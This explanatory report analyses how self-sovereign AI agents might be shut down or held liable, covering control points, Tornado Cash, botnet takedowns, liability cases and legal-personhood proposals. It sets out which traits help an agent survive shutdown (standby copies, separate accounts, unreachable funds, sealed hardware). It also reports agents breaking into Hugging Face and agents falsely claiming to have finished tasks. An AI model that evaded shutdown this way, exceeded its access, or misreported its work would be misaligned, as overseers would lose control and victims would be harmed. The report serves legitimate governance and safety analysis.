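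The incapacitation gap concerns only what the principal can do. A principal who has lost the password to an agent can't stop it, but the company that hosts it probably can.

### Six layers of control

Hu and Rong divide an AI system into six layers and describe a range of arrangements at each, from easily governed to ungovernable.

| Layer | A governable arrangement | An ungovernable arrangement |
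|---|---|---|
| Model | A company offers its model only to selected partners, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos | Strangers copy, alter and pass on an open-weight model |
| Training | A company trains the model on its own machines | Volunteers train it together over the internet, as they did with the 72-billion-parameter Covenant-72B |
| Compute | The agent runs on a large cloud company's machines | It runs on sealed processors that strangers rent out through an open market |
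| Harness | The provider sets the instructions and tools, as OpenAI does for ChatGPT | The harness rewrites itself, as in Spore.fun |
| Identity | A named person, whose identity the provider has checked, holds the account | The agent acts for itself and starts new agents with no person behind them |
| Ownership | One person or company can change the agent or shut it down | Nobody can override it |

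Training matters less than the other layers for stopping an agent that is already running, because the agent can keep using finished weights. Halting training matters more for preventing new agents, but if thousands of volunteers train a model together, no single participant can halt it. Hu and Rong call this the "No-Off Problem", a term they take from an earlier author.

They argue that control can fail even if no layer is fully decentralised, because partial decentralisation at several layers adds up to a system that no single intervention can govern. This is right if the agent can replace whatever it loses. Amazon can easily switch off an agent on its cloud, but if the agent has a second machine ready elsewhere, the shutdown only interrupts it.

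The layers can also help defenders. An agent needs a model, compute and usually money at the same time, so stopping it is about as hard as cutting off whichever of these is hardest for it to replace. Suppose an agent could use any of five models and twenty cloud companies, but only two services will convert its earnings into money those companies accept. If both services refused, the agent would stop once its savings ran out, whereas depriving it of machines would require all twenty cloud companies to refuse.

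Hu and Rong use Spore.fun, whose agents have produced five generations of descendants, as their example of decentralisation at every layer. They write that even the people who launched these agents can't inspect them, seize their funds or shut them down. But whoever owns the processors running the agents can still unplug them.

### What each control point can see and cut off

A model provider sees every request an agent sends to its model. It can stop all the copies of an agent that share an account at once by closing that account. But if a hundred copies have separate accounts, they may look like a hundred small customers. The provider might still connect them because each copy's harness keeps sending nearly the same instructions, though an agent could reword these.

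A cloud company can see who pays for a machine, how hard its processors are working and where it sends data. The company doesn't normally look inside its customers' machines, and sealed hardware would prevent it. It can switch a machine off without knowing what is on it, so its main difficulty is deciding which machines to switch off.

The owner of a hijacked computer might notice that it has slowed down, but wiping it removes only one copy of the agent. Owners of cheap devices such as TV boxes may never check them for it.

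Payment services, such as banks, card companies, cryptocurrency exchanges and stablecoin issuers, can freeze an agent's money or refuse to convert it, but this takes time to work. An agent that spends $168 a week and has already moved $2,000 out of their reach could run for nearly twelve more weeks. An agent that steals all its resources doesn't need payment services.

Internet providers see which addresses their customers contact and how much data they send, but encryption usually hides the contents, so a 54-gigabyte model looks much like a large video game. A provider can disconnect an infected customer, and the organisations that manage internet addresses can stop a particular address from working, which is how Conficker's defenders cut off its author. Blocking all of a cloud company's addresses to stop one agent would also cut off thousands of innocent customers.

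The operator should know more about the agent than anyone else, but may not know everywhere it is running. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, which the Gradient Institute wrote for the Australian government, warns of a "shadow population" of agents that an organisation believes it has shut down. OpenAI had a milder form of this problem in July 2026, when it overlooked one version of its research model. *AI Agents & Agency in the Internet Ecosystem* (Tang and Saadé, 2026) recommends recording agents' identities and permissions across systems, so that investigators can trace how authority passed from one agent to another. These records would also help an operator find the accounts it needs to close.

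| Control point | Virus-like agent with its own model | Utility-like agent on ordinary cloud services | Utility-like agent on decentralised infrastructure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Sees nothing and can cut off nothing | Sees every request; can close the account, which stops the agent unless it has another model | Sees nothing if the agent runs an open-weight model itself; otherwise sees requests and can refuse them |
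| Cloud company | Sees unusual activity on machines in its own data centres; can isolate those machines | Sees the account, the bill and the workload; can shut down every machine on the account | Has no role unless some of the machines are in its data centres |
| Host owner | May see a slowdown; can wipe one machine | Is usually the cloud company | Sees the workload but not what a sealed processor is doing; can unplug one machine |
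| Payment service | Sees nothing if the agent steals all it uses | Sees money coming in and going out; can freeze the account | Sees transfers on the public ledger; can freeze some coins or refuse to exchange them, but can't close the wallet |
| Internet provider | Sees large transfers and scanning; can disconnect infected customers | Sees encrypted traffic to the cloud company; can't easily block it without harming others | Sees encrypted traffic to many small hosts; can disconnect those on its own network |
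| The agent's operator | Sees only what the copies report; can stop them only if they accept its orders | Sees accounts and records; can stop the agent while it still has the passwords | Sees the wallet's public transactions; can stop the agent only if it kept the right to change the program |

### Tornado Cash

The usual example of an incapacitation gap is Tornado Cash, which is not an AI system. It is a set of smart contracts on Ethereum that hides where cryptocurrency came from. Users deposit coins in a shared pool and later withdraw the same amount to a new address, so an observer can't easily match deposits with withdrawals. Its founders gave up the ability to change the contracts that mix the coins.

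The US Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash in August 2022. Authorities said criminals had laundered more than $7 billion through it since 2019, much of it for North Korean hackers, according to Crypto Valley Journal's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm fights for acquittal in court* (2026). Dutch authorities arrested Alexey Pertsev, one of the founders, the same month. In May 2024 a Dutch court convicted him of money laundering and sentenced him to 64 months in prison. Tornado Cash's contracts kept accepting deposits after his conviction.

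The sanctions had more effect than the prison sentence. Hu and Rong cite research showing that much less money passed through Tornado Cash because companies that connect users to the blockchain obeyed the sanctions. The contracts did not change, and anyone who could reach them without those companies could still use them.

On 26 November 2024 the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit ruled that the sanctions exceeded the Treasury's powers (Levin, McDonald and colleagues, *Fifth Circuit Holds that OFAC May Not Maintain Sanctions on Cryptocurrency Mixer*). The law let the Treasury block property, and the court decided that the unchangeable contracts were not property because nobody could control them or keep others from using them. The Treasury has since lifted the sanctions.

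BCLP's *Fifth Circuit Rules OFAC Cannot Sanction Tornado Cash* points out that many similar projects keep some control over their services, so the ruling probably wouldn't protect them. This gives builders an awkward incentive to destroy any off switch, because doing so may let them escape sanctions.

The cases against the founders have continued. Pertsev left detention in early 2025 to work on his appeal. According to *Can Code Commit a Crime?* (2026), by the industry advocacy group DeFi Education Fund, the court had not set a date for the appeal by the time of a panel about him at Dutch Blockchain Week 2026, and the moderator hoped for a hearing in 2027.

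In the United States, a jury convicted another founder, Roman Storm, in August 2025 of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business. The jurors could not agree on charges of money laundering and evading sanctions. CryptoPotato's *DOJ Pushes for Retrial of Tornado Cash Developer Roman Storm* (2026) reports that prosecutors asked for an October 2026 retrial on those charges. Storm asked the judge to acquit him. At a hearing on his request in April 2026, a prosecutor said that creating Tornado Cash was not in itself a crime but that maintaining it might be.

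Maintenance matters because parts of Tornado Cash could still change. Most people presumably find it easier to use a website than to call a smart contract directly, and the developers may have had some control over the service's website. *Pertsev Appeal* (L33tz, 2025) is one spectator's account of a preliminary hearing where the two sides disputed how many users relied on that website. Prosecutors had said that most transactions went through it. The defence replied that the evidence was only 123 records from a single intermediary over one week. Closing the website would have made Tornado Cash less convenient, but a determined launderer could have used the service without it.

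Tornado Cash is harder to stop than most AI agents would be, because all its mixing happens on Ethereum itself, while an agent has to run its model somewhere else. An agent's money and rules could survive in smart contracts after its founder went to prison, but the agent couldn't use them without compute. But an agent could replace a website that closes, which Tornado Cash can't do.

### The argument that nobody can shut such an agent down

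People who think shutdown is impossible can argue that an agent can move to other machines before defenders clear the ones it is using. They can add that no single party controls all the machines it might use, and that authorities in different countries cooperate more slowly than software copies itself. Hu and Rong cite Bitcoin mining as a precedent, since miners moved to more permissive countries after China banned it in 2021.

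Those miners were people who could pack up their equipment or buy more. An agent can't move once someone switches off its only machine, so it has to prepare beforehand. It could keep a second copy running, but this would double the weekly bill, which is $168 to $336 for one copy. A cheaper method is to store a backup and have a small program on another server rent a new machine whenever the main one stops responding. The agent then depends on that program, the backup and the account that pays for them, and defenders who find any of these may be able to interrupt the move.

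The size of its model also limits where an agent can run. Even in compressed form, GLM-5.2 would need at least five data-centre processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each, and few owners leave such costly machines unwatched. A 27-billion-parameter model could run unnoticed on far more machines, so compute will limit agents' movement less as small models improve.

The hosts an agent runs on may all rely on something that one party controls, even though no single party controls every host. Agents that seem unrelated may also share such a dependency. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* reports that Moltbook had over 1.5 million agents, but security researchers could identify only about 17,000 people behind them. That is an average of about 88 agents per person. If each person's agents share a payment card or a model account, the company that provides it could stop all of that person's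 agents by closing it.

Police have also stopped networks that had no central server. In the botnet GameOver Zeus, which stole bank passwords, infected machines passed orders to one another. In 2014 the FBI, police in other countries and several security companies broke the links between these machines and redirected the machines to servers they controlled. US prosecutors charged a Russian, Evgeniy Bogachev, with running the botnet, but he stayed in Russia, where they could not arrest him. In the Tornado Cash case, by contrast, the authorities jailed a founder but the program kept running.

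Such victories don't always last. In January 2021 police from eight countries took over the servers that controlled Emotet, a botnet that installed other criminals' malware. That April they used those servers to send the infected machines an update that removed Emotet. Criminals had rebuilt it by November, but the operation was still well worth doing because it stopped Emotet for about ten months.

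All of these operations attacked the connection between the infected machines and the people who controlled them. Such attacks would work less well against a virus-like agent that carries its own model, because its copies need no orders. They would do more damage to a design like the Toronto worm, whose weaker copies depend on a few stronger machines.

Copying can be faster than legal cooperation. Palisade's agents crossed four countries in under three hours, while one government's formal request to another for evidence can take months. If the number of copies doubles every three days, it grows about a thousandfold during a month's delay, provided there are enough machines. The same delay gives a utility-like agent that runs as a single copy one more month of operation.

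But defenders don't need a treaty request for every copy. Companies can close accounts under their own terms, and Hugging Face shut out OpenAI's agents within about two days of the first break-in. When a version of the Conficker worm used addresses registered in about a hundred countries, defenders arranged most of the necessary blocking within weeks. Nobody could order all the companies, researchers and organisations that manage addresses to help, but they cooperated voluntarily because nearly all of them wanted the worm gone.

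So no single refusal is sure to stop a well-prepared agent, and delay can do harm, but several refusals together might still stop it. An agent is most likely to survive them if it has a small model, separate accounts, savings that payment companies can't reach, and copies that can run independently. No known agent has all of these.

Qu and colleagues argue that central control by cloud companies and governments can make self-sovereign agents rarer but can't prevent them altogether, because agents can spread across providers and countries. Attempts at control may even encourage developers to build agents that are harder to stop, because a developer whose agent keeps losing accounts has a financial reason to make it less dependent on any one company.

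This reply is convincing for agents in general, because people can always release another one. It is weaker for any particular agent, which will die out if controls keep shutting down its copies faster than new ones appear.

Whether any self-sovereign agents are running at a given time depends partly on how long each one lasts. Suppose people release one a month, at random times. If each lasts two months on average, at least one will be running about 86% of the time. If defenders cut the average to ten days, that falls to about 28%. These numbers are only illustrative, but most people would consider that a large improvement, even though some agents would still exist. Qu and colleagues warn that even a few could matter, as early malware and botnets did, but agents that last ten days would have much less time to cause harm or improve their methods.

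### When people rely on the agent

Even when defenders could shut an agent down, they may hesitate because people rely on it.

Suppose a thousand small clinics use an agent to translate for their patients, and it starts running some of its work on other people's servers without permission. Each server's owner can remove it without harming many patients. The cloud company that hosts most of the agent could stop the theft by closing the agent's account, but then patients and doctors couldn't understand each other until the clinics found a replacement.

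When an agent provides a service, its users need notice of a shutdown so that they can save their records and find a replacement, but the agent can read the notice too. Thirty days' notice would give it ample time to open new accounts, move its savings and copy itself elsewhere. Defenders who want to remove a worm plan in secret and act everywhere at once, but doing that here would cut off the people who depend on the service without warning. Defenders could reduce the harm by arranging a replacement first, but only if they can copy the records users need without alerting the agent.

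Tornado Cash has had sympathetic users as well as criminal ones. According to DeFi Education Fund, Bota Jardemalie, a human rights lawyer who received asylum after Kazakhstan pursued her, told the Dutch panel that such tools protect activists from governments that use financial rules against them. An authority that shuts down such a service has to weigh activists' safety against the harm done by money launderers, because both groups use the same contracts.

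It is also unclear who would have the right to make that decision. In *Sovereign Agents*, Hu and Rong draw on the political scientist Stephen Krasner, who distinguishes authority, a recognised right to act, from control, which a party can exercise by force or technical means without that right. Tornado Cash shows that a party can have one without the other. The Dutch court had authority over Pertsev, but neither the court nor Pertsev controlled the contracts. The Treasury could greatly reduce the use of Tornado Cash, but an American court ruled that it lacked the authority to do so in that way.

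When an agent runs across many companies, each company controls only its own accounts and a court can give orders only to companies in its jurisdiction, so neither can halt the whole agent. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* compares the problem to financial markets, where exchanges can suspend trading when prices fall too fast. The companies that agents depend on have no similar arrangement and no forum in which to agree on a halt. It is also unclear what legal protection a company would have if it triggered a halt and interrupted other people's business. A cloud company that hosts a popular agent might therefore prefer to wait for a court order, even if its staff think the agent should be stopped.

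Countries already have ways to close an essential business without cutting off its customers. When an energy supplier fails in Britain, the regulator can move its customers to another supplier. In other industries, a court may appoint an administrator to keep a failed company running until someone takes it over. The administrator can do this because the law gives them control of the company's accounts and the staff can hand over the passwords. If an agent generated its own keys inside sealed hardware, perhaps nobody could hand them over.

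## Who is responsible when no one is in control

Stopping an agent does not compensate the people it has already harmed. They need to find someone who owes them an explanation or money. Hu and Rong call it an accountability gap when nobody can identify such a person or organisation.

An accountability gap differs from two older problems because it leaves no one to question. In the first, so many people in a large organisation may contribute to a bad outcome that nobody can say whose fault it was. In the second, investigators know exactly who was involved, but those people had too little knowledge or control to deserve blame.

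Hu and Rong argue that no responsible party exists in fully decentralised AI. This is hard to accept for any agent running today, because somebody configured and started it. Even Spore.fun's fifth generation descends from agents that people launched. In practice, the problem is usually that nobody can find the responsible person or prove what they did.

Who caused a harm, who deserves blame for it and who must pay for it are separate questions. When a fraudster tricks someone into sending money by bank transfer within the UK, the fraudster causes the loss and deserves the blame. But since October 2024, British banks have had to refund most of these customers, up to £85,000, with the sending and receiving banks splitting the cost.

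Even the cause of an AI agent's action can be hard to establish. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes two weeks in which twenty researchers tried to make six agents misbehave. Each agent had an owner, who set it up and could withdraw its permissions, and a provider, which supplied the model. The agents sometimes obeyed other people who could talk to them but had no authority over them. If such an agent leaks a secret, the stranger who asked, the owner who gave it access and the provider that trained it have all contributed. The agent's own account may be unreliable, because several agents in the study reported finishing tasks when the state of the computer showed they had not.

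### When the company is known

OpenAI was clearly accountable for the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, since it owned the model, ran the agents and acknowledged what they had done. How much it was to blame is less clear, and depends on how much its staff should have understood from the warning signs they saw from May onwards.

Criminal guilt is harder still to establish. The American law under which a jury convicted Robert Morris generally requires that someone intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation. Morris meant his worm to do that, whereas OpenAI had tried to keep its agents off the internet. The agents recognised in their reasoning that the attack was unethical, which would count heavily against a human hacker, but a court can't convict software. There may therefore be no one to convict for an attack that would have been a serious crime if people had carried it out.

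Regulators can still investigate. On 30 September 2026, an official of the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection and competition law, confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. According to Axios, the investigation began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack. An investigation does not establish that anyone broke the law, but the Commission can at least demand documents from these companies, which it could not do if nobody could identify an agent's operator.

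### Matthias's argument

Andreas Matthias, a programmer who became a philosopher, introduced the term "responsibility gap" for machines that learn. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued roughly as follows:

1. It is just to hold people responsible for something only if they had enough control over it, meaning that they knew the relevant facts and could freely choose between alternatives.
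2. With an ordinary machine, somebody has that control. The manual tells the operator what the machine will do, so the operator answers for normal use and the manufacturer for defects.
3. A learning machine changes its behaviour while it operates. Its manufacturer can't predict what it will do, and it has to make mistakes in order to learn.
4. People often can't supervise it either, because it works too fast, has information they lack or would cost too much to watch.
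5. For some of the machine's actions, therefore, nobody has enough control for others to hold them responsible justly.
6. Society can't realistically do without such machines, so it has to deal with the gap.

Under the older arrangement, someone who burns a house down while using a candle normally is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. Matthias contrasts this with a lift that learns a building's traffic patterns and one day leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, so he misses an expensive meeting. The manufacturer can reply that the lift has changed its own program since installation and that nobody could have predicted this mistake.

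Most of today's AI agents don't fit the third premise exactly, because their weights stay fixed after training. But the premise still holds, because their notes and instructions change as they work, and developers can't predict their behaviour well even on the first day.

One objection is that releasing a system nobody can control is itself blameworthy. A drunk driver may have little control at the moment of a crash, but we blame him for deciding to drive. Matthias partly addresses this in a footnote. He accepts that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling risky lifts without a proper warning, but adds that there may have been no safer alternative. That defence is reasonable for a system that has to coordinate sixteen lifts in a ninety-floor tower, but weak for someone who releases an agent without an off switch, because the builder could have included one and society has no pressing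 need for agents that lack it.

The objection shows that the builder deserves blame, but perhaps not for everything the agent goes on to do. If someone releases an agent to sell translations and it commits fraud a year later, that person has taken a reckless risk with other people's money. That is wrong, but most people would think it less bad than committing the fraud.

Another objection is that the law can make people pay without showing that they had control. Under strict liability, the keeper of an escaped tiger must pay for the injuries it causes, however strong the cage was. Matthias says he will usually treat moral and legal responsibility together, which makes his argument seem to rule out compensation as well as blame. But he also describes how compensation and blame can separate. If a remote-controlled vehicle on Mars falls into a hole during a sandstorm because radio signals take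 twenty minutes to arrive, nobody is at fault and society shares the cost, which is partly what taxes and insurance are for.

Strict liability works well for the cases Matthias describes, where the manufacturer is easy to find. It does much less to close the accountability gap, because a victim still needs a defendant who can pay. Qu and colleagues doubt that legal risk will deter people who release agents anonymously, whether as an experiment, out of conviction or to do harm. Matthias told The Irish Times in 2023 that closing the responsibility gap meant tackling companies such as Google and Apple, and the rich "who can afford to ignore every rule". An abandoned agent may have no such company running it, though one may have trained its model.

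### An abandoned agent that commits fraud

Suppose a company publishes the weights of a capable model. A programmer uses them to build an agent, tells it to earn money and to copy itself when it can afford to, and then loses interest. A year later, thirty copies are running on rented cloud machines and ten on computers that the agent has hijacked. One copy advertises a flat that doesn't exist, and a student sends it $20,000 for a year's rent.

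No court seems to have decided such a case, and the law varies between countries. In the United States, the student's legal position would probably be as follows.

| Party | Negligence | Product liability | Agency law | Criminal law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company that published the weights | Weak claim | Weak claim | No claim, as the agent did not act for the company | No offence unless it meant to help a fraud |
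| Programmer who built the agent | Best claim, but the loss is purely financial | Weak claim, as the programmer sold nothing | Uncertain | Possible offence, depending on what the programmer intended |
| Cloud company | Weak claim, at least until somebody warns it | No claim, as its machines worked properly | No claim | No offence without knowledge of the fraud |
| Owners of the hijacked computers | Very weak claim, as they are victims too | No claim | No claim | No offence |

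To win a negligence claim, the student must show that someone owed her a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and thereby caused her loss. Releasing a self-copying agent and then ignoring it looks careless, but American courts are reluctant to award damages for purely financial losses that one stranger carelessly causes another. Her $20,000 loss is therefore harder to recover than the cost of treating a broken leg would be.

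The company that published the weights can also argue that thousands of people use its model lawfully and that the programmer's choices led to the fraud. The student's case would be stronger if the company had published the weights after its own tests showed the model defrauding people.

Product liability can make a seller pay for injuries from a defective product even if the seller was careful. Qu and colleagues cite a 2025 case in which a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss a product liability suit against the developers of an AI chatbot after a teenager's suicide. The judge did not decide whether the developers were liable. The ruling would help the student only a little, because she has lost money but suffered no physical injury, and neither the company nor the programmer sold her anything.

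European law has the same limits. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, treats software, including AI, as a product. But it exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, and it does not cover purely financial losses.

Agency law determines when one person answers for what another does on their behalf. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) cites the main American rules. A principal is liable for acts they authorised or later approved, and for carelessness in choosing or supervising the agent. An employer is also liable for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, but usually not for those they commit purely for their own ends. All these rules assume that the agent is a person. A court could instead treat the software as the programmer's tool, which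 makes sense while someone is using it but less sense a year after they have abandoned it. A programmer who knew the software was committing fraud and still collected the money would be much more likely to be held liable, because taking the money would look like approval.

In *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, Krook (2026) explains why criminal law may find nobody guilty. Fraud requires an intention to deceive. In law the agent has no mind, the programmer asked only for money, and the company couldn't foresee this particular crime. If the agent had hired someone online to hand the student a set of keys, that person might honestly have believed the flat was real. English law can punish a person who encourages or assists a crime as if they had committed it, but only if they intended to help.

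A programmer who told an agent to hijack computers could be convicted, as Morris was, even without intending any damage. If the agent began hijacking computers on its own, the programmer probably could not be convicted.

Krook proposes filling the gap partly with new offences. Users and the people whom agents hire would be strictly liable for risks that are common knowledge, and anyone who knowingly bypassed a model's safeguards would commit a crime. Developers would be strictly liable for public harm and systemic risks. The rule for hired people seems harsh, since a courier may see only one small, innocent-looking part of a plan. Krook also considers prosecuting the agents themselves but finds it impractical.

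All of these claims depend on evidence the student may never get. She has a wallet address and an advertisement, and she might trace them to a hijacked computer whose owner knows nothing. Identifying the model would not identify the programmer, because anyone could have downloaded the weights. The cloud company's records might show who paid for the first machine, but later copies could have opened their own accounts and paid with their own earnings.

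An agent's copies may also have disappeared by the time anyone investigates. Arbel and colleagues imagine a homeowner who lets an assistant improve a slow internet connection. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself and consults other companies' models, and the home network ends up using a defence contractor's connection without permission. When investigators arrive three months later, some of the helper agents no longer exist, and nobody admits to running the one that approved the change.

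To recover her money, the student has to link the fraud to this group of copies, link the group to the programmer, and bring the programmer before a court, and the programmer has to be able to pay. If each of these four steps had a 50% chance of success, her chance of recovering the money would be about 6%. A $20,000 claim would then be worth about $1,250 on average, well below what most lawyers would charge to pursue it, so the programmer might never face a claim even if the law was on the student's side.

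### A paid service whose owner has died

Suppose a woman runs a translation agent for 300 small businesses, each of which pays $20 a month. She dies, and her family doesn't know about the agent. The subscriptions continue to cover its bills. Eight months later, it starts charging customers for translations it never made.

The evidence is much better here. The customers know which service charged them, and the card company and the cloud company both have the owner's name. There is probably money too, since the service takes in $6,000 a month. If it costs $1,000 a month to run, it has accumulated $40,000 since the owner died. The difficulty is that nobody alive has been looking after it.

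The money and the business normally belong to her estate. Customers can claim against the estate for breach of contract, which avoids the problem with purely financial losses in the student's case. They might also argue that the owner was negligent because she made no arrangements for her death. But if the executor has already paid the debts and distributed the property, customers may have to pursue the heirs. Heirs often owe no more than they inherited, and a deadline for claims may protect them. Product liability adds little, since the customers have again lost only money.

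Under American agency law, even a human agent's authority ends once the agent learns that the principal has died. The owner's death therefore weakens any argument that she authorised the false charges. Prosecutors can't charge a dead person, and relatives who know nothing about the service have committed no crime. But if they find out, let the false charges continue and keep the proceeds, they could be prosecuted and could also be liable to the customers.

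The case would have been easier if the woman had run the service through an ordinary company. The company would have survived her, her heirs would have inherited it, and the customers would have known whom to sue. The case would have been harder if the agent had kept its earnings in a wallet whose key existed only inside sealed hardware. Her estate might then have owned $40,000 that the executor couldn't spend, even to refund the customers.

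### Organisations without a company

Sometimes thousands of people share decisions about an agent. Such groups often form a decentralised autonomous organisation, or DAO, which decides by votes recorded on a blockchain, usually with one vote per token. Many DAOs have never registered as companies.

American courts have been willing to treat decentralized autonomous organizations (DAOs) as partnerships. People who run a business together for profit can be partners even if they never meant to be, and each partner can be liable for all the partnership's debts. In *Sarcuni v. bZx DAO* (2023), thieves had stolen about $55 million in cryptocurrency after tricking a developer. A federal court in California let users of the service sue holders of its voting tokens for negligence, because they had plausibly claimed that the holders were partners.

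*Samuels v. Lido DAO* (2024) applied similar reasoning to professional investors. The judge allowed claims against three investment firms to proceed because the complaint described how they took part in running the DAO, but dismissed the claims against a fourth because the complaint lacked such details about it. Neither ruling established that the defendants had to pay, since the courts assumed at that stage that the allegations were true.

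The Commodity Futures Trading Commission also sued a DAO directly, delivering the papers to Ooki DAO through a help box on the DAO's website and a post in its online forum. Nobody appeared in court to defend the organisation, and in June 2023 a judge imposed a penalty of $643,542 and ordered the website offline. A judgment against a group with no known treasurer may be hard to collect, however.

These cases could matter for agents with tokens. People who bought GOAT, the token associated with Truth Terminal, mostly hoped its price would rise. Holders of a Spore.fun agent's token vote on the traits of its child agents, so they are more plausibly running something together. If a child agent caused harm, a court might see them as partners. Someone with $50 of tokens could then in theory owe millions, though in practice victims would sue the holders who are rich and identifiable.

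That risk gives members a reason to register their DAO. Wyoming has let DAOs become limited liability companies since 2021. Doing so normally protects members' personal property from the organisation's debts and gives victims a named organisation to sue. Several scholars now propose something similar for AI agents.

### Giving the agent a legal identity

Qu and colleagues suggest giving self-sovereign agents a limited legal identity, without the rights of a human being. Victims could sue an agent, and courts could fine it, freeze or seize its funds, or order it to stop. The law could also require it to carry insurance or post a bond, which is money set aside to pay future claims.

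A ship can do enormous damage while its owner is abroad or hidden behind a chain of companies, so maritime law has long let victims sue the ship itself. If nobody appears to defend it, the court can have it sold to pay the claim. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) applies this precedent to an AI agent that pays its own server costs and outlives its owner. A court could seize the agent's operating funds or "arrest" its software.

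Leibo and colleagues treat personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that a society can combine differently for different purposes. An agent could have a duty to pay damages without having a right to vote, and no one would need to decide whether it was conscious. The bundle can also consist mainly of duties that people owe to the legal person. New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person in 2017, in recognition of the local Māori people's relationship with it as an ancestor. Leibo and colleagues imagine that a family might one day feel similar duties towards an AI modelled on a dead grandmother. The translation agent needs personhood like the ship's, which would make the agent itself liable for damages.

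A ship is a better target for a lawsuit than most agents, however, because it is valuable, there is only one of it, and it has to enter a port eventually. An agent that rents its machines and has $2,000 in a wallet could repay only a tenth of the student's loss. If forty copies have separate wallets, a court also has to decide whether a judgment against one copy applies to the others.

Arbel and colleagues explain why this matters with the example of twins, Anna and Betty. If a court punishes Anna for Betty's crime, Betty has no reason to behave better. But if the twins care only that one of them succeeds, Anna will willingly confess to Betty's crimes, or transfer her own money to Betty to keep a court from seizing it. The court then has to punish both to deter either. Copies of an agent could be like either pair, and it may be impossible to tell which from outside.

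They propose the Algorithmic Corporation, or A-corp, which would own property, make contracts and appear in court under its own name. Identifiable people would own it, and AI systems would run it. The AI system in charge would hold a digital key and could give others limited permissions, such as authority to make purchases of up to $100. Whatever an AI system did with those credentials would count as the A-corp's act, so the A-corp couldn't escape liability by blaming a copy that had exceeded its role.

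Courts would then not need to know which copies share a goal. Arbel and colleagues argue that every agent needs money and compute, whatever its goal. An AI system managing an A-corp would therefore avoid sharing its key with systems that might waste the A-corp's resources or break the law and expose it to damages. Badly run A-corps would lose their money and disappear. A copy that escaped without an A-corp would find it hard to buy compute, because sellers would prefer customers they could sue.

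This approach is promising for utility-like agents, which buy what they need and have something to lose. It would have helped the translation customers by giving them a named owner, a fund and a record of each transaction. It would do little for the student, because her fraudster's programmer had no reason to set up an A-corp, and an agent that steals its compute can ignore sellers who prefer to deal with A-corps. Hu and Rong also point out that an A-corp gives victims someone to address but gives that person no control over an agent running on infrastructure that nobody can shut down.

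*Agents, Inc* (Werbach, 2026) proposes three levels of legal recognition for agents. The lowest level gives an agent only a unique identifier. The middle level creates a legal entity with protections, including limited liability, that encourage people to join. The top level also requires the agent to have a bond held by a smart contract and an agreed procedure for settling disputes.

Werbach expects this to give insurers the information they need to offer cover, which would attract more agents without a government mandate. Arbel and colleagues doubt that voluntary schemes are enough. Customers can refuse to deal with an uninsured agent, but pedestrians hit by an AI-driven car have no such choice. Fraudsters and money launderers may also prefer agents that nobody can trace.

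### Whether this would protect the people who profit

The main objection to all these proposals is that owners could use an agent's legal identity to keep the profits and leave victims with the losses. Under limited liability, a company's owners normally lose no more than they put in. This encourages people to invest, but it also makes some harmful gambles worthwhile for them.

For example, suppose an owner puts $5,000 into an A-corp that will earn her $50,000 but has a 10% chance of causing $1 million of harm. The expected harm is $100,000, twice the profit, so the project should not go ahead. But if she withdraws the profits as they arrive and can lose only her $5,000, her expected loss is $500. To deter her, the law would have to put about $500,000 of her money at risk.

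Qu and colleagues recognise this danger. They want a legal identity to add a source of compensation without excusing anyone. People who materially enabled an agent's release or benefited from it would remain liable, especially if they had left out required safeguards. Under this approach, the owner in the example would have to pay for the harm herself if she had skipped those safeguards.

Arbel and colleagues favour limited liability but reply that owners can still be held liable in some cases. Courts can already "pierce the corporate veil", making owners pay personally when, for example, they have abused a company or left it without enough money. Other laws let creditors recover assets that an owner has moved to avoid paying them. Arbel and colleagues would accept broader personal liability, or even unlimited liability, if experience showed that owners were escaping too easily. Werbach also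 relies on courts piercing the veil.

These replies work reasonably well against an owner whom a court can find, but piercing the veil usually takes a lawsuit, and many victims can't afford one. A bond is more reliable because the money is set aside before anything goes wrong, but it can be too expensive for small agents. The translation service, with a surplus of $5,000 a month, would need more than eight years to save $500,000. It would have to pay an insurer or bonding company to take on the risk, and that company might refuse to cover an agent that nobody supervises.

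Hu and Rong worry about the opposite injustice, that the human owner of an A-corp might have to pay for what an agent does when she can neither change it nor switch it off. They borrow the idea of a "moral crumple zone", in which the nearest human takes the blame for an automated system they barely control. This is a serious concern for someone who inherits an agent and immediately tries to stop it, but a much weaker excuse for someone who chose to give up control and kept collecting the income.

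Responsibility therefore depends largely on what counts as enabling or benefiting from an agent's release. A test that covers everyone who gains anything could reach the company that published the weights, the cloud company that rented out the machines and the small investor with $50 of tokens. Limiting the test to people who take a share of the profits and have a say in how the agent works would exclude a programmer who releases an agent for fun and earns nothing from it.

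## Whether to ban, register or technically constrain such agents

A victim can sue only after an agent has done harm. Governments and companies can act earlier by restricting which agents people may build, making agents identify themselves, or designing computers and payment systems to block some agents. Current AI laws do a little of this, but they impose duties on known companies and barely cover agents whose owners have vanished.

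### What the law requires now

The European Union's AI Act covers companies anywhere in the world that sell AI systems or models in the EU, as well as systems whose output people use there. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) concludes that most agents count as AI systems under the Act, but not necessarily as high-risk ones. Most of the Act's duties apply only to high-risk systems, which are those that form part of certain regulated products or that their providers intend for one of eight sensitive areas, such as education or the courts. An agent that sells translations or trades cryptocurrency would normally be in neither group.

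Even for high-risk systems, the duties start only in December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type. Providers will then have to let a person interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar, which is the closest the Act comes to banning agents without an off switch.

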